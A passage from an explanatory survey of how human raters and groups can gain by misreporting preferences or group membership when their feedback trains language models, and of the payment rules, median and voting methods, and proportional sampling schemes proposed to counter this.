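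When the provider charges nothing, almost any group can provably gain by polarizing the rewards it reports. A group that likes some answers more than others, but sees at least some value in all of them, can always gain by reporting a lower reward for the answer it likes least. If rewards have to sum to 1, it adds the difference to its favorite. This works whatever the other groups report, so the group doesn't need to know anything about them. The proof assumes that training never reduces any answer's probability to zero.

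For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size and two possible answers, X and Y. The first group values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and the second group has the opposite values. The original model gives each answer half the time, and the penalty weight is 1. If both groups report honestly, the system keeps that even split, and each group gets an average reward of 0.75. If the first group instead reports 0 for Y, the system gives X 62 percent of the time, which raises the first group's average to 0.81 and lowers the second's to 0.69. If the second group also reports 0 for X, both averages return to 0.75, but either group would then get less if it alone went back to reporting honestly.

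A group that already values its least favorite answer at zero can't report a lower value for it. For this case, Sun and colleagues estimate how slightly raising or lowering each reported reward would change the group's true payoff. If any such change would affect the payoff, honesty is not the group's best strategy, and they argue that this condition will nearly always hold. This second result requires a smooth penalty.

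In simulations, five groups had random preferences over ten possible outcomes, and one group moved some of its reported reward from its least favorite outcome to its favorite. Across 100,000 trials, moving 0.001 raised the group's payoff by an average of 0.001, and moving up to 0.1 raised it by 0.018.

They also trained versions of Llama 2, a small language model, for two groups at a time. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted summaries that were good overall and the other wanted summaries that were faithful to the original text. In both tests, the group that exaggerated its preferences benefited.

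The clearest figures come from a test with three groups, one wanting an assistant to be helpful, one harmless and one funny. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from scores that other researchers had published for trained models. The helpfulness group had three members, and the other groups had one and four. The helpfulness group reported β times its own rewards plus (1 − β) times the others', so it reported honestly at β = 1 and exaggerated its disagreement with the other groups at larger β.

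| β | Value to the helpfulness group | Total value to all groups | Charge under Sun and colleagues' payment rule | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.79 | 5.37 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.37 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 3.54 | 3.70 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.58 | −1.58 |

Mild exaggeration changed nothing, because the provider was choosing from a limited set of models. At β = 3, the lying group got the model it liked best, and the other two groups got nothing they valued. Only one group lied, so the test does not show what would happen if all three did. The last two columns show how the payment rule made lying unprofitable.

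### Taking the median of each weight

A developer who estimates each rater's reward function separately can combine the estimates in ways that pooled comparisons would not allow. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so they propose a method without them. The method fits weights to each rater's comparisons alone, then takes the median of each weight across raters. Around each rater's estimate, it draws a region that probably contains the weights behind that rater's choices. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across the medians those regions permit.

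Taking the median of answers' scores can reward lying, as an earlier example showed, but the median of weights works here, assuming that the average feature values the system's policies can produce form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. If the features are length and formality, each running from −1 to 1, the system must be able to produce every combination, including answers that are long and casual or short and formal.

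In such a box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the raters' median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if that median is negative, so the raters in effect decide each feature by a separate majority vote.

If a rater wants longer answers and the median weight on length is positive, they already get the longest answers available. If the median is negative, they can't make it positive by exaggerating, because its sign depends on how many raters are on each side of zero. Pretending to want shorter answers could only hurt them. Lying about formality wouldn't get them longer answers either, because the system sets the two features independently. If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof.

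Exaggerating can benefit a rater when the available policies don't form a box. Suppose the system must always give either answer A or answer B from the maximin example, and three raters have weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (2, 0.8). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so A scores 0.8, B scores 0.75, and the system gives A. If the first rater reports (2, 0), the median weights become 2 and 0.6, so A scores 1.3, B scores 1.5, and the system gives B. The first rater's payoff again rises from ½ to ¾.

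Real chatbots probably don't satisfy the assumption. An answer can't be both very short and very detailed, and the features a reward model learns need not vary independently.

Noise also makes the method only approximately strategyproof, because an honest rater's estimated weight can fall on the wrong side of zero by chance. A rater can exaggerate to make that less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

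gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons each rater makes, and C a constant. The coverage term κ is large if the rater's comparisons give little information about features that some policy could produce. Raters can't change κ, because the developer chooses which answers they compare. If each rater makes four times as many comparisons, the limit on what a rater can gain is halved.

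A second bound limits how much welfare the method loses compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ C₁ × √(d × log(k/δ)/k) + C₂ × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × (coverage of the best policy)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from errors in the estimates. The second term grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make at least four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same size.

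This requires a lot of data. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features and the four or so examples that each PRISM rater supplied in the LoRe experiment, √(d/n) is about 32 before the formula multiplies it by the number of raters. Even with 8 features and 20 comparisons per rater, it is 0.63. These are worst-case limits, and real losses may be much smaller. A developer can reduce the number of features by learning them from all raters, but then the raters can influence the features, which the proof assumes are fixed.

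The first term has a more serious problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, for any distribution of tastes without heavy tails, but this is not true of skewed distributions. Suppose 60 percent of raters put a weight of 1 on the number of links in an answer, and the other 40 percent put a weight of −3. The median is 1, so the system includes as many links as it can. But the average is −0.6, so raters as a whole would be best off with as few links as possible. Adding more raters with the same mix of tastes makes this outcome more certain. The bound is credible if tastes are roughly symmetric, but when they are skewed, a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones.

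### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues also split the choice of a policy into independent votes, but without assuming a box. In their setting, the system will face a known set of questions, each with two possible answers. Each rater's weights imply a preference on every question, which the system counts as a vote. They prove that this is strategyproof under majority rule and any other rule where gaining a vote never hurts an answer.

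Raters can't gain by lying because each vote is between only two options, and the strength of a preference doesn't count. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give each rater the same average payoff as the separate votes would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

They assume that the system knows each rater's reported weights exactly, so they avoid the noise that limits Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. Their rule also depends on having only two answers per question. If Freedman's jury voted on two answers at a time, a juror with an accurate model could not gain by lying about any given pair. But whoever chose the pair would have a lot of power over the result, and if the winner of one vote then faced another answer, jurors would again have a reason to vote strategically.

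### Charging groups for their influence

Sun and colleagues' payment rule keeps the policy that maximizes total welfare and charges each group for what its presence costs the others. It is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard way to make honest bidding the best strategy in an auction. Let O(π) be the total value of a policy π to all the other groups, minus the training penalty. The group pays

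O(best policy without this group) − O(chosen policy)

After paying, it is left with

its own value from the chosen policy + O(chosen policy) − O(best policy without this group)

The group's report can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to everyone's welfare, including the penalty, calculated from the group's true rewards and the rewards the others reported. The provider maximizes this sum when the group reports its true rewards, so honesty is the group's best strategy whatever the others report.

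When the helpfulness group in the test reports honestly, the provider chooses a model that is as good for the other groups as the one it would have chosen without that group, so the group pays nothing. When the group misreports at β = 3, the other groups lose a total of 4.58, and the group pays that amount. The same payment rule removes the gain from overstating a group's size.

Payments go only from the groups to the provider, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. This arrangement suits companies or hospitals that already planned to share the cost of training. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for common penalties such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, no payment rule that makes honesty optimal can charge less unless the provider sometimes pays a group. The provider can refund money, but a group's refund must not depend on its own report.

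The provider bears the cost of calculating the charges. To find out what the others would have had without each group, it has to train another model for every group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can compare the final model with versions it saved during training. This needs no extra training, but the saved versions depend on the group's report, so honesty may no longer be optimal.
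- It can train the extra models only briefly. Honesty remains optimal, but the final model may serve the other groups better than a half-trained one would, in which case the provider has to pay the group.

Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee. If the provider's reward model for a group is off by at most ε on every answer, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards.

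Sun and colleagues note that their payments don't work for the maximin rule, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group instead of a sum. No payment rule can always make honesty optimal under maximin. Suppose one rater values answer A at 5 and answer B at 6. If a second rater values A at 10 and B at 9, maximin selects B. If the second rater instead values A at 4 and B at 3.5, maximin selects A. To make honesty optimal for the second rater in both cases, a payment rule would have to charge that rater at least 1 more for A than for B, but no more than 0.5 more, which is impossible.

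All of the first rater's reports that produce the same answer must carry the same charge, since otherwise the rater would submit the cheapest of them. In the first case, the rater prefers A by 1 but is supposed to accept B, so A has to cost at least 1 more than B. In the second case, the rater prefers A by only 0.5 and is supposed to accept it, so A can cost at most 0.5 more than B, which contradicts the first condition.

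### Charging raters for reported probabilities

Park and colleagues apply the same idea to individual raters, who report probabilities instead of picking a winner. The system chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each rater pays the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance from the pooled opinion. They prove that if each rater wants only a pooled opinion close to their own and a small payment, honesty is every rater's best strategy and the pooled opinion maximizes welfare.

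Suppose one rater's true opinion is 60 percent for the first answer and 40 percent for the second, while the other two raters' are 20 and 80. If the system measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it pools the reports by taking their geometric mean and rescaling. If all three report honestly, the pooled opinion is 31 and 69. The first rater could move it to their true opinion of 60 and 40 by reporting 98 percent for the first answer.

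| First rater reports for the first answer | Pooled opinion | Distance from the first rater's true opinion | Charge | Total cost to the first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 31% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 60% | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Without the charge, the lie would pay. With it, the lie costs the rater three times as much as honesty.

The honest rater still pays 0.07, and the other two pay 0.02 each. People with unusual views pay more even when they tell the truth, as with the payments that Chakarov and colleagues propose for federated learning.

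These charges are much easier to calculate than those of Sun and colleagues, because the developer can work out the pooled opinion with each rater left out by a simple optimization, without retraining a language model. It is less clear who would collect them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could tax raters, or that an AI company could impose what they call a negative payment. A company that hires its raters could deduct the charge from their wages, but it would have to pay enough to keep people with unusual views from leaving.

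Both payment rules also assume that satisfaction can be measured in money. Comparisons show how much a rater prefers one answer to another relative to the noise in their choices, but not how much they would pay to get the answer they prefer. If the first rater in the example cared ten times as much about the pooled opinion as the formula assumes, the charge would be too small to deter lying, because honesty would cost them 1.76 and claiming 98 percent would cost only 0.76.

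A payment rule meant to make raters honest would give hired raters who do not care about the result a reason to copy the majority. They lose nothing if the pooled opinion is far from their own, so only the charge matters to them. They can avoid it entirely by reporting what they expect the others' pooled opinion to be, because that report does not change the result.

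## Sampling answers in proportion to the population's preferences

Under distributional pluralism, a joint policy can give different answers, each in proportion to the share of a chosen population that favors it, so a view held by 20 percent of them appears in about 20 percent of replies. A majority can't keep a minority's view out of the replies, and in the exact version of this design no rater can gain by lying.

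### What a lie could change under each kind of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish distributional pluralism from two other goals. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, one reply sets out every reasonable view. Under steerable pluralism, the reply follows a chosen view. In Wu and Bodhwani's example about car-free streets, an Overton reply would describe all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility would argue from that priority. A distributional model would give one position per reply, choosing each position in proportion to its support.

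Sorensen and colleagues suggest choosing which views an Overton reply should include by polling people on which answers are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support. If a view needs the support of 30 raters and has exactly 30, one of them who finds it reasonable but dislikes it can remove it from every reply by calling it unreasonable. Overton replies can also make fringe views look as common as mainstream ones, so Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has. That would give raters a reason to inflate those figures too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give Overton replies.

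A user steering a finished model gains nothing by asking for a view they don't want. But the raters whose comparisons taught the model how to express that view could have distorted it for everyone who asks for it, or lied about belonging to the group that holds it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalized reward models as steerable pluralism, and raters for these models still have the incentives to misreport that shared features and clusters create.

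Under distributional pluralism, a report can only add to one answer's share. With 1,000 raters, each controls a tenth of a percentage point.

### Drawing one rater at random

Suppose each rater names the answer they most want the system to give. Giving answers in exact proportion to these favorites is the same as drawing a rater at random for every reply and giving the answer that rater named, a method called random dictatorship. A rater's report matters only when the draw picks them, and then they get whatever they named, so naming their true favorite is best.

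Exaggerating doesn't help a rater because only their favorite answer counts. This also holds for raters who want to influence what other people read, since everyone gets the same policy. Such raters have no influence over others when models are fully separate, but proportional sampling gives them a little, and they use it best by reporting honestly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled training can come close to this rule. They assume that each question has two answers, that the training questions match the ones people later ask, and that the system samples answers using the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of maximizing reward. Raters then get the same average payoffs as if the system drew a rater for each question and copied that rater's choice. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and each supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question,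 this procedure is random dictatorship.

Real raters don't always pick the answer they prefer, so a model that copies their choices sometimes gives them the answer they like less. They can avoid this by always picking the answer they prefer, as they could with a separate model held close to its starting point. Raters who can choose how many comparisons to submit can also gain by submitting more, because this makes them more likely to be selected in the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore require the developer to set each rater's chance of being selected in advance.

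Leaving out rare answers gives raters a new reason to lie. Sorensen and colleagues note that a harmful view would appear often if many people held it, and suggest limiting the system to reasonable answers. Suppose the developer does this by dropping any answer with less than 5 percent support. Of 100 raters, 48 favor A, 48 favor B, and four favor C but prefer B to A. If everyone is honest, the system drops C and gives A and B equally often. If the four C-raters name B instead, B's share rises from 50 to 52 percent. Even if only one of them switches, B's share rises slightly above 50 percent, so each has a reason to lie alone.

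### Gibbard's theorem

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considers rules under which each voter ranks all the options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. He proves that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that are either unilateral, meaning only one voter's ballot can affect the result, or duple, meaning only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

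Drawing a ballot from a hat is a lottery over unilateral rules, and drawing two options at random and putting them to a majority vote is a lottery over duple rules. Gibbard calls both unattractive.

The second lottery can select two options that every voter likes less than some third option. Gibbard proves, in a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, that if a rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another one, the only strategyproof rules for three or more options are lotteries over dictators. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that the only such lottery that treats all voters equally gives each the same chance of being the dictator. A developer who wants all of these properties has to sample answers in proportion to how many raters favor them.

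The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. If raters' preferences are weights on features, some rankings can't occur. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that more rules are then strategyproof, including their rule of taking a separate majority vote on each question.

Gibbard also shows that the theorem fails when ballots allow ties. Ties would be common with chatbots because a rater may like two wordings equally. In his counterexample, a second voter chooses among the options that the dictator ties for first place. This rule stays strategyproof when the voters are drawn in random order, so ties need not give raters a reason to lie.

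### The compromise that nobody ranks first

Random dictatorship never gives an answer that nobody ranks first, even if everyone ranks it second. Suppose two raters have different favorites, and each values their own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0, and a compromise at 0.8. Random dictatorship gives each rater an average of 0.5, though both would prefer to get the compromise every time.

Gibbard uses a case like this to prove that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof rule that always avoids such waste is one with a fixed dictator. With k raters and k different favorites, each rater would get only 1/k. Still, if rewards can't be negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k, the most that strategyproof methods can guarantee, because each rater gets their favorite at least that often.

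Ordinary RLHF tends to make the opposite error. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics say it rewards blandness.

Random dictatorship also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer an answer. If nine raters prefer A by 0.01 each and one prefers B by 1, it picks A 90 percent of the time, though a coin toss would leave the raters better off in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst cases, random dictatorship achieves no more than an arbitrarily small fraction of the best policy's gain over a coin toss. But they found only limited losses when they tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

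Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, look for rules that share power proportionally without ignoring compromises. Under one of these, the Nash Lottery, voters rate the options and the system picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ (over voters) log(the voter's average rating of the outcome)

In the example with two raters, honest ratings lead to the compromise every time. If one rater rates the compromise at 0.25 instead of 0.8, the system gives the compromise two-thirds of the time and that rater's favorite one-third of the time. The liar's average rises from 0.8 to 0.87, while the other rater's falls to 0.53. If both report 0.25, the system never gives the compromise, and each rater averages 0.5.

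Strategic raters can still get the compromise. If both misreport by rating it at 0.5, and the system breaks ties in its favor, they get it every time, just as they would if they were honest, and neither can gain by changing their report. Heitzig and Simmons prove that, in situations like this, an option that everyone likes almost as much as their favorite is certain to win.

They also simulated over 2.5 million group decisions, scoring each voter's satisfaction from 0 for their least preferred option to 100 for their favorite. Random dictatorship averaged 57, the Nash Lottery 61, and plurality and instant-runoff voting both 67. Strategic voters had no clear advantage over lazy ones. Another of their rules, MaxParC, lets voters agree to support a compromise only if enough others do. It matched the Nash Lottery's score with less randomness.

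### Estimating shares from pooled comparisons

Random dictatorship requires data on each rater's favorite, but ordinary training data pool everyone's comparisons. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how close to proportional a policy can get with only pooled data.

Suppose 501 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, RLHF gives A every time. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons. If two of A's supporters switched to B, both methods would give B every time, whereas proportional sampling would raise B's share by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could gain by lying here, because there are only two answers. With a third answer, raters can sometimes cause the same kind of switch by misreporting.

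Pooled comparisons can't reveal the exact shares. Kim and colleagues give an example of two populations that produce identical data:

| Population | Rankings, best to worst | Favor A | Favor B | Favor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One-third each: ABC, BAC, CAB | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | Two-thirds ABC, one-third CBA | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. Random dictatorship would treat the populations differently, but a method that uses only these figures can't.

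The data do set a ceiling on each share. Raters whose favorite is A choose it over every other answer, so their share can't be larger than A's lowest win rate against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this lowest win rate u, and give each answer a probability proportional to its u:

probability of an answer = its u / the sum of u over all answers

In the example, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B and C, so the system gives those answers 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time. Every group gets at least three-quarters of its proper share, whichever population is real. In general, the guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the u values, which a developer can calculate from the data.

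That guarantee can be weak when there are many possible answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of answers. With 20 answers, the limit is a tenth of each group's share.

### How far a group can push its favorite

Suppose all the raters who favor one answer, a share w of the population, coordinate their lies. They can't raise their favorite's u, because they already choose it every time. They can lower the u of other answers by ranking them last, but never below the share of raters who favor each one, and those shares add up to 1 − w. Therefore

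probability of the group's favorite ≤ u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2

For a group of 10 percent, the final bound is 55 percent, compared with exactly 10 percent under random dictatorship. The middle expression is often much lower. It is 10 percent if nobody else likes the group's favorite, which makes u 0.1, and 25 percent if u is 0.3.

The limit is high only when many other raters also like the answer. Suppose ten of 100 raters favor A, while each of the other 90 has a favorite that no one else shares and ranks A second. Then A beats any rival in 99 percent of comparisons, and the system gives it 52 percent of the time even though everyone is honest. Those ten raters are heavily over-represented, but the other 90 may well prefer this to random dictatorship, which would give each of them their favorite only 1 percent of the time.

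Kim and colleagues call this property population-bounded manipulability, and they stress that it is not strategyproofness. It limits how over-represented a group can become, but a group can still gain by lying. In one of their examples, 30 percent of raters rank the answers ABC, 45 percent BAC and 25 percent CAB. The B-raters can gain by pretending to rank A last:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
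| Share of raters who favor it | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Kim and colleagues' method, honest reports | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Kim and colleagues' method, B-raters rank A last | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| RLHF, honest reports | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RLHF, B-raters rank A last | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The lie switches every reply from A to B under RLHF, but raises B's share of replies by only nine percentage points under Kim and colleagues' method. In this case, the increase happens to make the policy exactly proportional to the population's preferences.

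Kim and colleagues assume that a group cares only about how often its favorite answer appears. If the B-raters also like A, lying can hurt them, because it makes A less common. In this example, they do better by being honest if C is worth nothing to them and A is worth more than about 64 percent as much as B.

### Tests on films and chatbots

The clearest test of manipulation used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings in each of 50 runs and measured how much more often a group's favorite film appeared after the group lied. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under a version of their method that slightly favors majority winners, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

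Proportionality made the recommendations less popular overall. In its basic form, the method gave every group at least 49 percent of its proportional share, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some groups nothing. But raters preferred its recommendations to randomly chosen films only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. Some loss is unavoidable, because recommending other groups' favorites means sometimes passing over the majority winner.

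The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. In a test with 1,000 simulated raters and ten colors, the worst-served group got 9 percent of its share. It got almost nothing under direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated populations in which 80 percent wanted one kind of answer and 20 percent wanted another. When the groups disagreed about how expert an answer should sound, the worse-served group got 14 percent of its share, compared with 13 percent under direct preference optimization. When they disagreed about friendliness, the figures were 50 and 38 percent. These results fall well short of the exact proportionality that the theory predicts when there are only two answers. Part of the gap may be measurement error, since GPT-4.1 sorted the model's answers into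 the two kinds. Kim and colleagues regard the tests as initial evidence, and measured the gain from lying only for the films.

### Keeping each rater's data separate

A developer who knows which rater made each comparison can easily tell apart the two populations in the earlier example. A third of raters in the first population choose B over both A and C, and no one in the second does. The developer can count how many raters favor each answer and sample answers in exactly those proportions, so raters again can't do better than reporting truthfully.

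For a fixed question with a few possible answers, such as the one about car-free streets, the developer can ask people for their favorite. But with 20 answers, finding a rater's favorite by comparing two at a time takes at least 19 comparisons, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Chatbots also mostly get questions that no rater has seen, so personal reward models have to predict each rater's favorite.

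Prediction errors distort the shares. Suppose 90 percent of raters favor A and 10 percent favor B, and the models predict the wrong favorite for one in five raters in each group. The system then gives B 26 percent of the time. Models that in practice rely on the population average, as Eldagla and colleagues' did, distort the shares in the opposite direction. If the models predict the same favorite for every rater, drawing a rater at random always produces that answer and never the minority's.

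If the models shared features to reduce these errors, a false report could change other raters' predicted favorites, so honesty might no longer be a rater's best strategy. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the features are fixed and that the system knows each rater's weights.

Checking the overall shares may not reveal errors in the personal models. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives A half the time overall, which is the correct share. The mistake would show only if the system answered each group separately.

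## Misreporting which group one belongs to

Some systems ask raters for information about themselves, such as their age, nationality or political leaning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from demographic attributes, group membership and other information about raters as one of two main approaches to preferences that differ between people. When a system asks for this information, a rater may lie to gain weight in a joint policy, to change the answers another group receives, or to receive that group's answers.

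### Gaining weight in a joint policy

Developers can give every group the same weight, so that a large group doesn't outweigh a small one. Suppose 100 raters report how many worked examples they want in an answer. The 90 raters in one group want none, and the 10 in the other want ten each. The system averages the reports within each group, then averages the two results to get 5 examples. If every rater counted equally, it would give 1.

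If two groups of 90 and 10 raters each get half of the weight, each member of the larger group controls 0.5/90 of the result, or about 0.6 percent. A member who claims to belong to the smaller group controls 0.5/11, or about 4.5 percent, which is about eight times as much. The other 89 raters lose nothing, because they all agree and their group keeps its half of the weight. If ten raters switch, they make up half of the smaller group, and each controls 2.5 percent.

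Once 40 members of the larger group have switched, both groups have 50 members, every rater counts equally again, and the system gives 1 example. If all but one of the larger group's members switch, the system gives about 0.5 examples, so the ten raters who want examples have half the influence they would have had without groups. They could respond by switching to the nearly empty group. If one of them did, the system would give about 3 examples.

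Raters can gain by misreporting their group even when honest comparisons are their best choice. Suppose a system has one group of 90 raters and another of 10. It tosses a coin to pick a group, then draws a rater from that group at random and gives that rater's favorite answer. Naming one's true favorite is still best, as under ordinary random dictatorship. But a majority rater who claims to belong to the minority raises their chance of selection from 1 in 180 to 1 in 22. Kim and colleagues' bound on how over-represented a group can become doesn't rule this out either, because their method counts every rater equally.

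### Rules that favor badly served groups

Under the maximin rule, the value of a false label depends on why a group is badly served. If a rater's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the number of examples they want and the number they get, the system gives 5 examples when labels are honest, which leaves both groups with an average dissatisfaction of 25. A majority rater who claims to belong to the smaller group also has a dissatisfaction of 25, so that group's average doesn't change and the system still gives 5. The number falls only once more than ten majority raters have switched.

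Suppose the chatbot also handles the smaller group's dialect badly, which adds 120 to each true member's dissatisfaction. That group is then worse off whatever number the system picks, so the rule depends only on the smaller group's wishes and gives 10 examples. A rater in the larger group has no influence under their true label. If they switch labels, they become one of 11 people whose wishes decide the result, and the number of examples drops to 9.1.

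| Majority raters who switch | Equal weight per group | Maximin, no other difference between the groups | Maximin, chatbot also handles the dialect badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A few false labels move the result less under maximin than under equal weighting when the groups differ only in how many examples they want. But if one group has a lasting disadvantage, a single false label moves the result twice as far under maximin as under equal weighting.

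Group-robust training gradually produces a similar result. A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts its members' choices. After each round of training, the developer multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose both groups start with half the weight, the smaller group has the higher loss, and η times the difference in losses stays at 0.1. After 30 rounds, the smaller group has about 95 percent of the weight. A majority rater who claims to belong to the smaller group then has about 160 times as much influence as one who doesn't, compared with eight times under equal weighting.

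Raters who lie about their group can keep the difference in losses large, because a group with opposing views is hard to predict. Normally the difference would shrink as training gave the smaller group more weight. If every member picks the same kind of answer 95 percent of the time, the lowest possible average loss for the group is 0.20. If one member in 11 picks the opposite kind just as consistently, it rises to 0.39. Because this disagreement raises the loss just as a model that fits the group poorly would, the training method may raise the group's weight further.

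### When a false label has a cost

In these examples the label only sets weights, and everyone gets the same policy, so raters lose nothing by lying about their group. If the label also determines which model a person uses, lying gets them a model that suits them less well. Suppose the developer trains one chatbot for each group. A majority rater who claims to belong to the smaller group then gets 9.1 examples in every answer instead of none. Someone who only wants good answers for themselves has no reason to lie in this case.

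Someone who wants to change what the smaller group reads might still claim to belong to it, even though they would then get that group's chatbot themselves. If ten majority raters do this, the smaller group's chatbot gives 5 examples instead of 10, and the ten raters have to put up with those answers too. Hired raters who never use the chatbot don't have this problem, and users can avoid it by opening a second account.

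People may also lie about their group solely to get another group's model. If a chatbot restricts what it tells anyone under 18, a 15-year-old who wants the unrestricted version has a reason to claim to be 25. A patient might pose as a doctor to get franker advice about doses. Some people have unusual tastes for their group, so another group's model suits them better. If training has ended, these lies don't affect the answers other people get, though they may bypass a restriction meant to protect the person lying. But if the developer keeps training on users' feedback, the teenager's choices also change the model that adults receive.

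### Imitating another profile

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) formally models what someone gains and loses by pretending to be another type of person. In the model, a regulator pays people to choose a greener option, such as cycling, and pays more to those who need more persuasion. A keen cyclist may therefore pose as a reluctant one. The paper cites evidence that such behavior occurs in practice, with some people working less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed.

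The regulator infers each person's profile from their past choices, so the cyclist has to keep behaving like someone else. The net benefit of imitation is the gain from larger subsidies minus the loss from choices that don't suit the cyclist's own tastes.

Suppose the cyclist values a bike trip £1 more than a car trip. They pretend to like both equally because the regulator offers £1 per bike trip to people with no preference and nothing to keen cyclists. Trip choices follow the same logistic formula as raters' comparisons, with the value of a car trip set to zero.

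| What the cyclist does | Share of trips by bike | Average benefit per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | 73% | £0.73 |
| Imitates, while the regulator still offers nothing | 50% | £0.50 |
| Imitates, once the regulator offers £1 | 73% | £1.46 |
| Declares the false profile, and the regulator believes it at once | 88% | £1.76 |

The last row describes a system that relies on declared labels. Araldo and colleagues show that a liar then loses nothing by manipulating the system, because they can go on choosing whatever they like. They criticize earlier research for assuming this, which they think led to overly pessimistic conclusions about personalized policies.

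When the regulator has to learn from behavior, they prove that

gain in period t ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D/2)

Here R is the difference between the imitator's average benefit at the largest subsidy and at the smallest. D is the most that a single choice can reveal about whether the person is being honest or imitating, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If C is the smallest cost of imitation per period, then imitation can't pay in any period where

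t < 1 + (2/D) × (C/R)²

A regulator who finds it hard to tell profiles apart is therefore better protected against imitation, although honest people then get subsidies that fit them less well. The protection can also be brief. In the cycling example, C is 0.23, R is 0.96 and D is 0.11, so the formula rules out a gain only for the first two trips. In the long run imitation is profitable, because it yields £1.46, twice the honest benefit.

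Simulations based on travel data from London gave a more encouraging result. They used three profiles, favoring cycling, public transport and driving, with subsidies of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. The cyclist did better by being honest when the regulator had to infer the profile, but by imitating another profile when the regulator believed the imitation immediately.

These results apply best to users whose group a chatbot infers from ordinary use, because acting like someone else then means having conversations they don't want. They apply less well to raters, because a rater who picks the worse of two answers loses nothing at that moment, whereas a cyclist who drives has to sit through the trip. The model also covers one person at a time and assumes that nobody's choices affect anyone else's subsidy, so it doesn't cover lying to get more weight in a joint policy. It assumes, too, that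 an imitator keeps up the act forever, but someone who dropped it once the regulator was convinced could do better, at least for a while.

### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

The closest case that researchers have studied in detail is the selection of citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly chosen people who recommend policy on an issue. Organizers invite a random sample of the public. Those who accept report features such as their age, education and opinions, and an algorithm draws a panel from them that meets quotas for these features.

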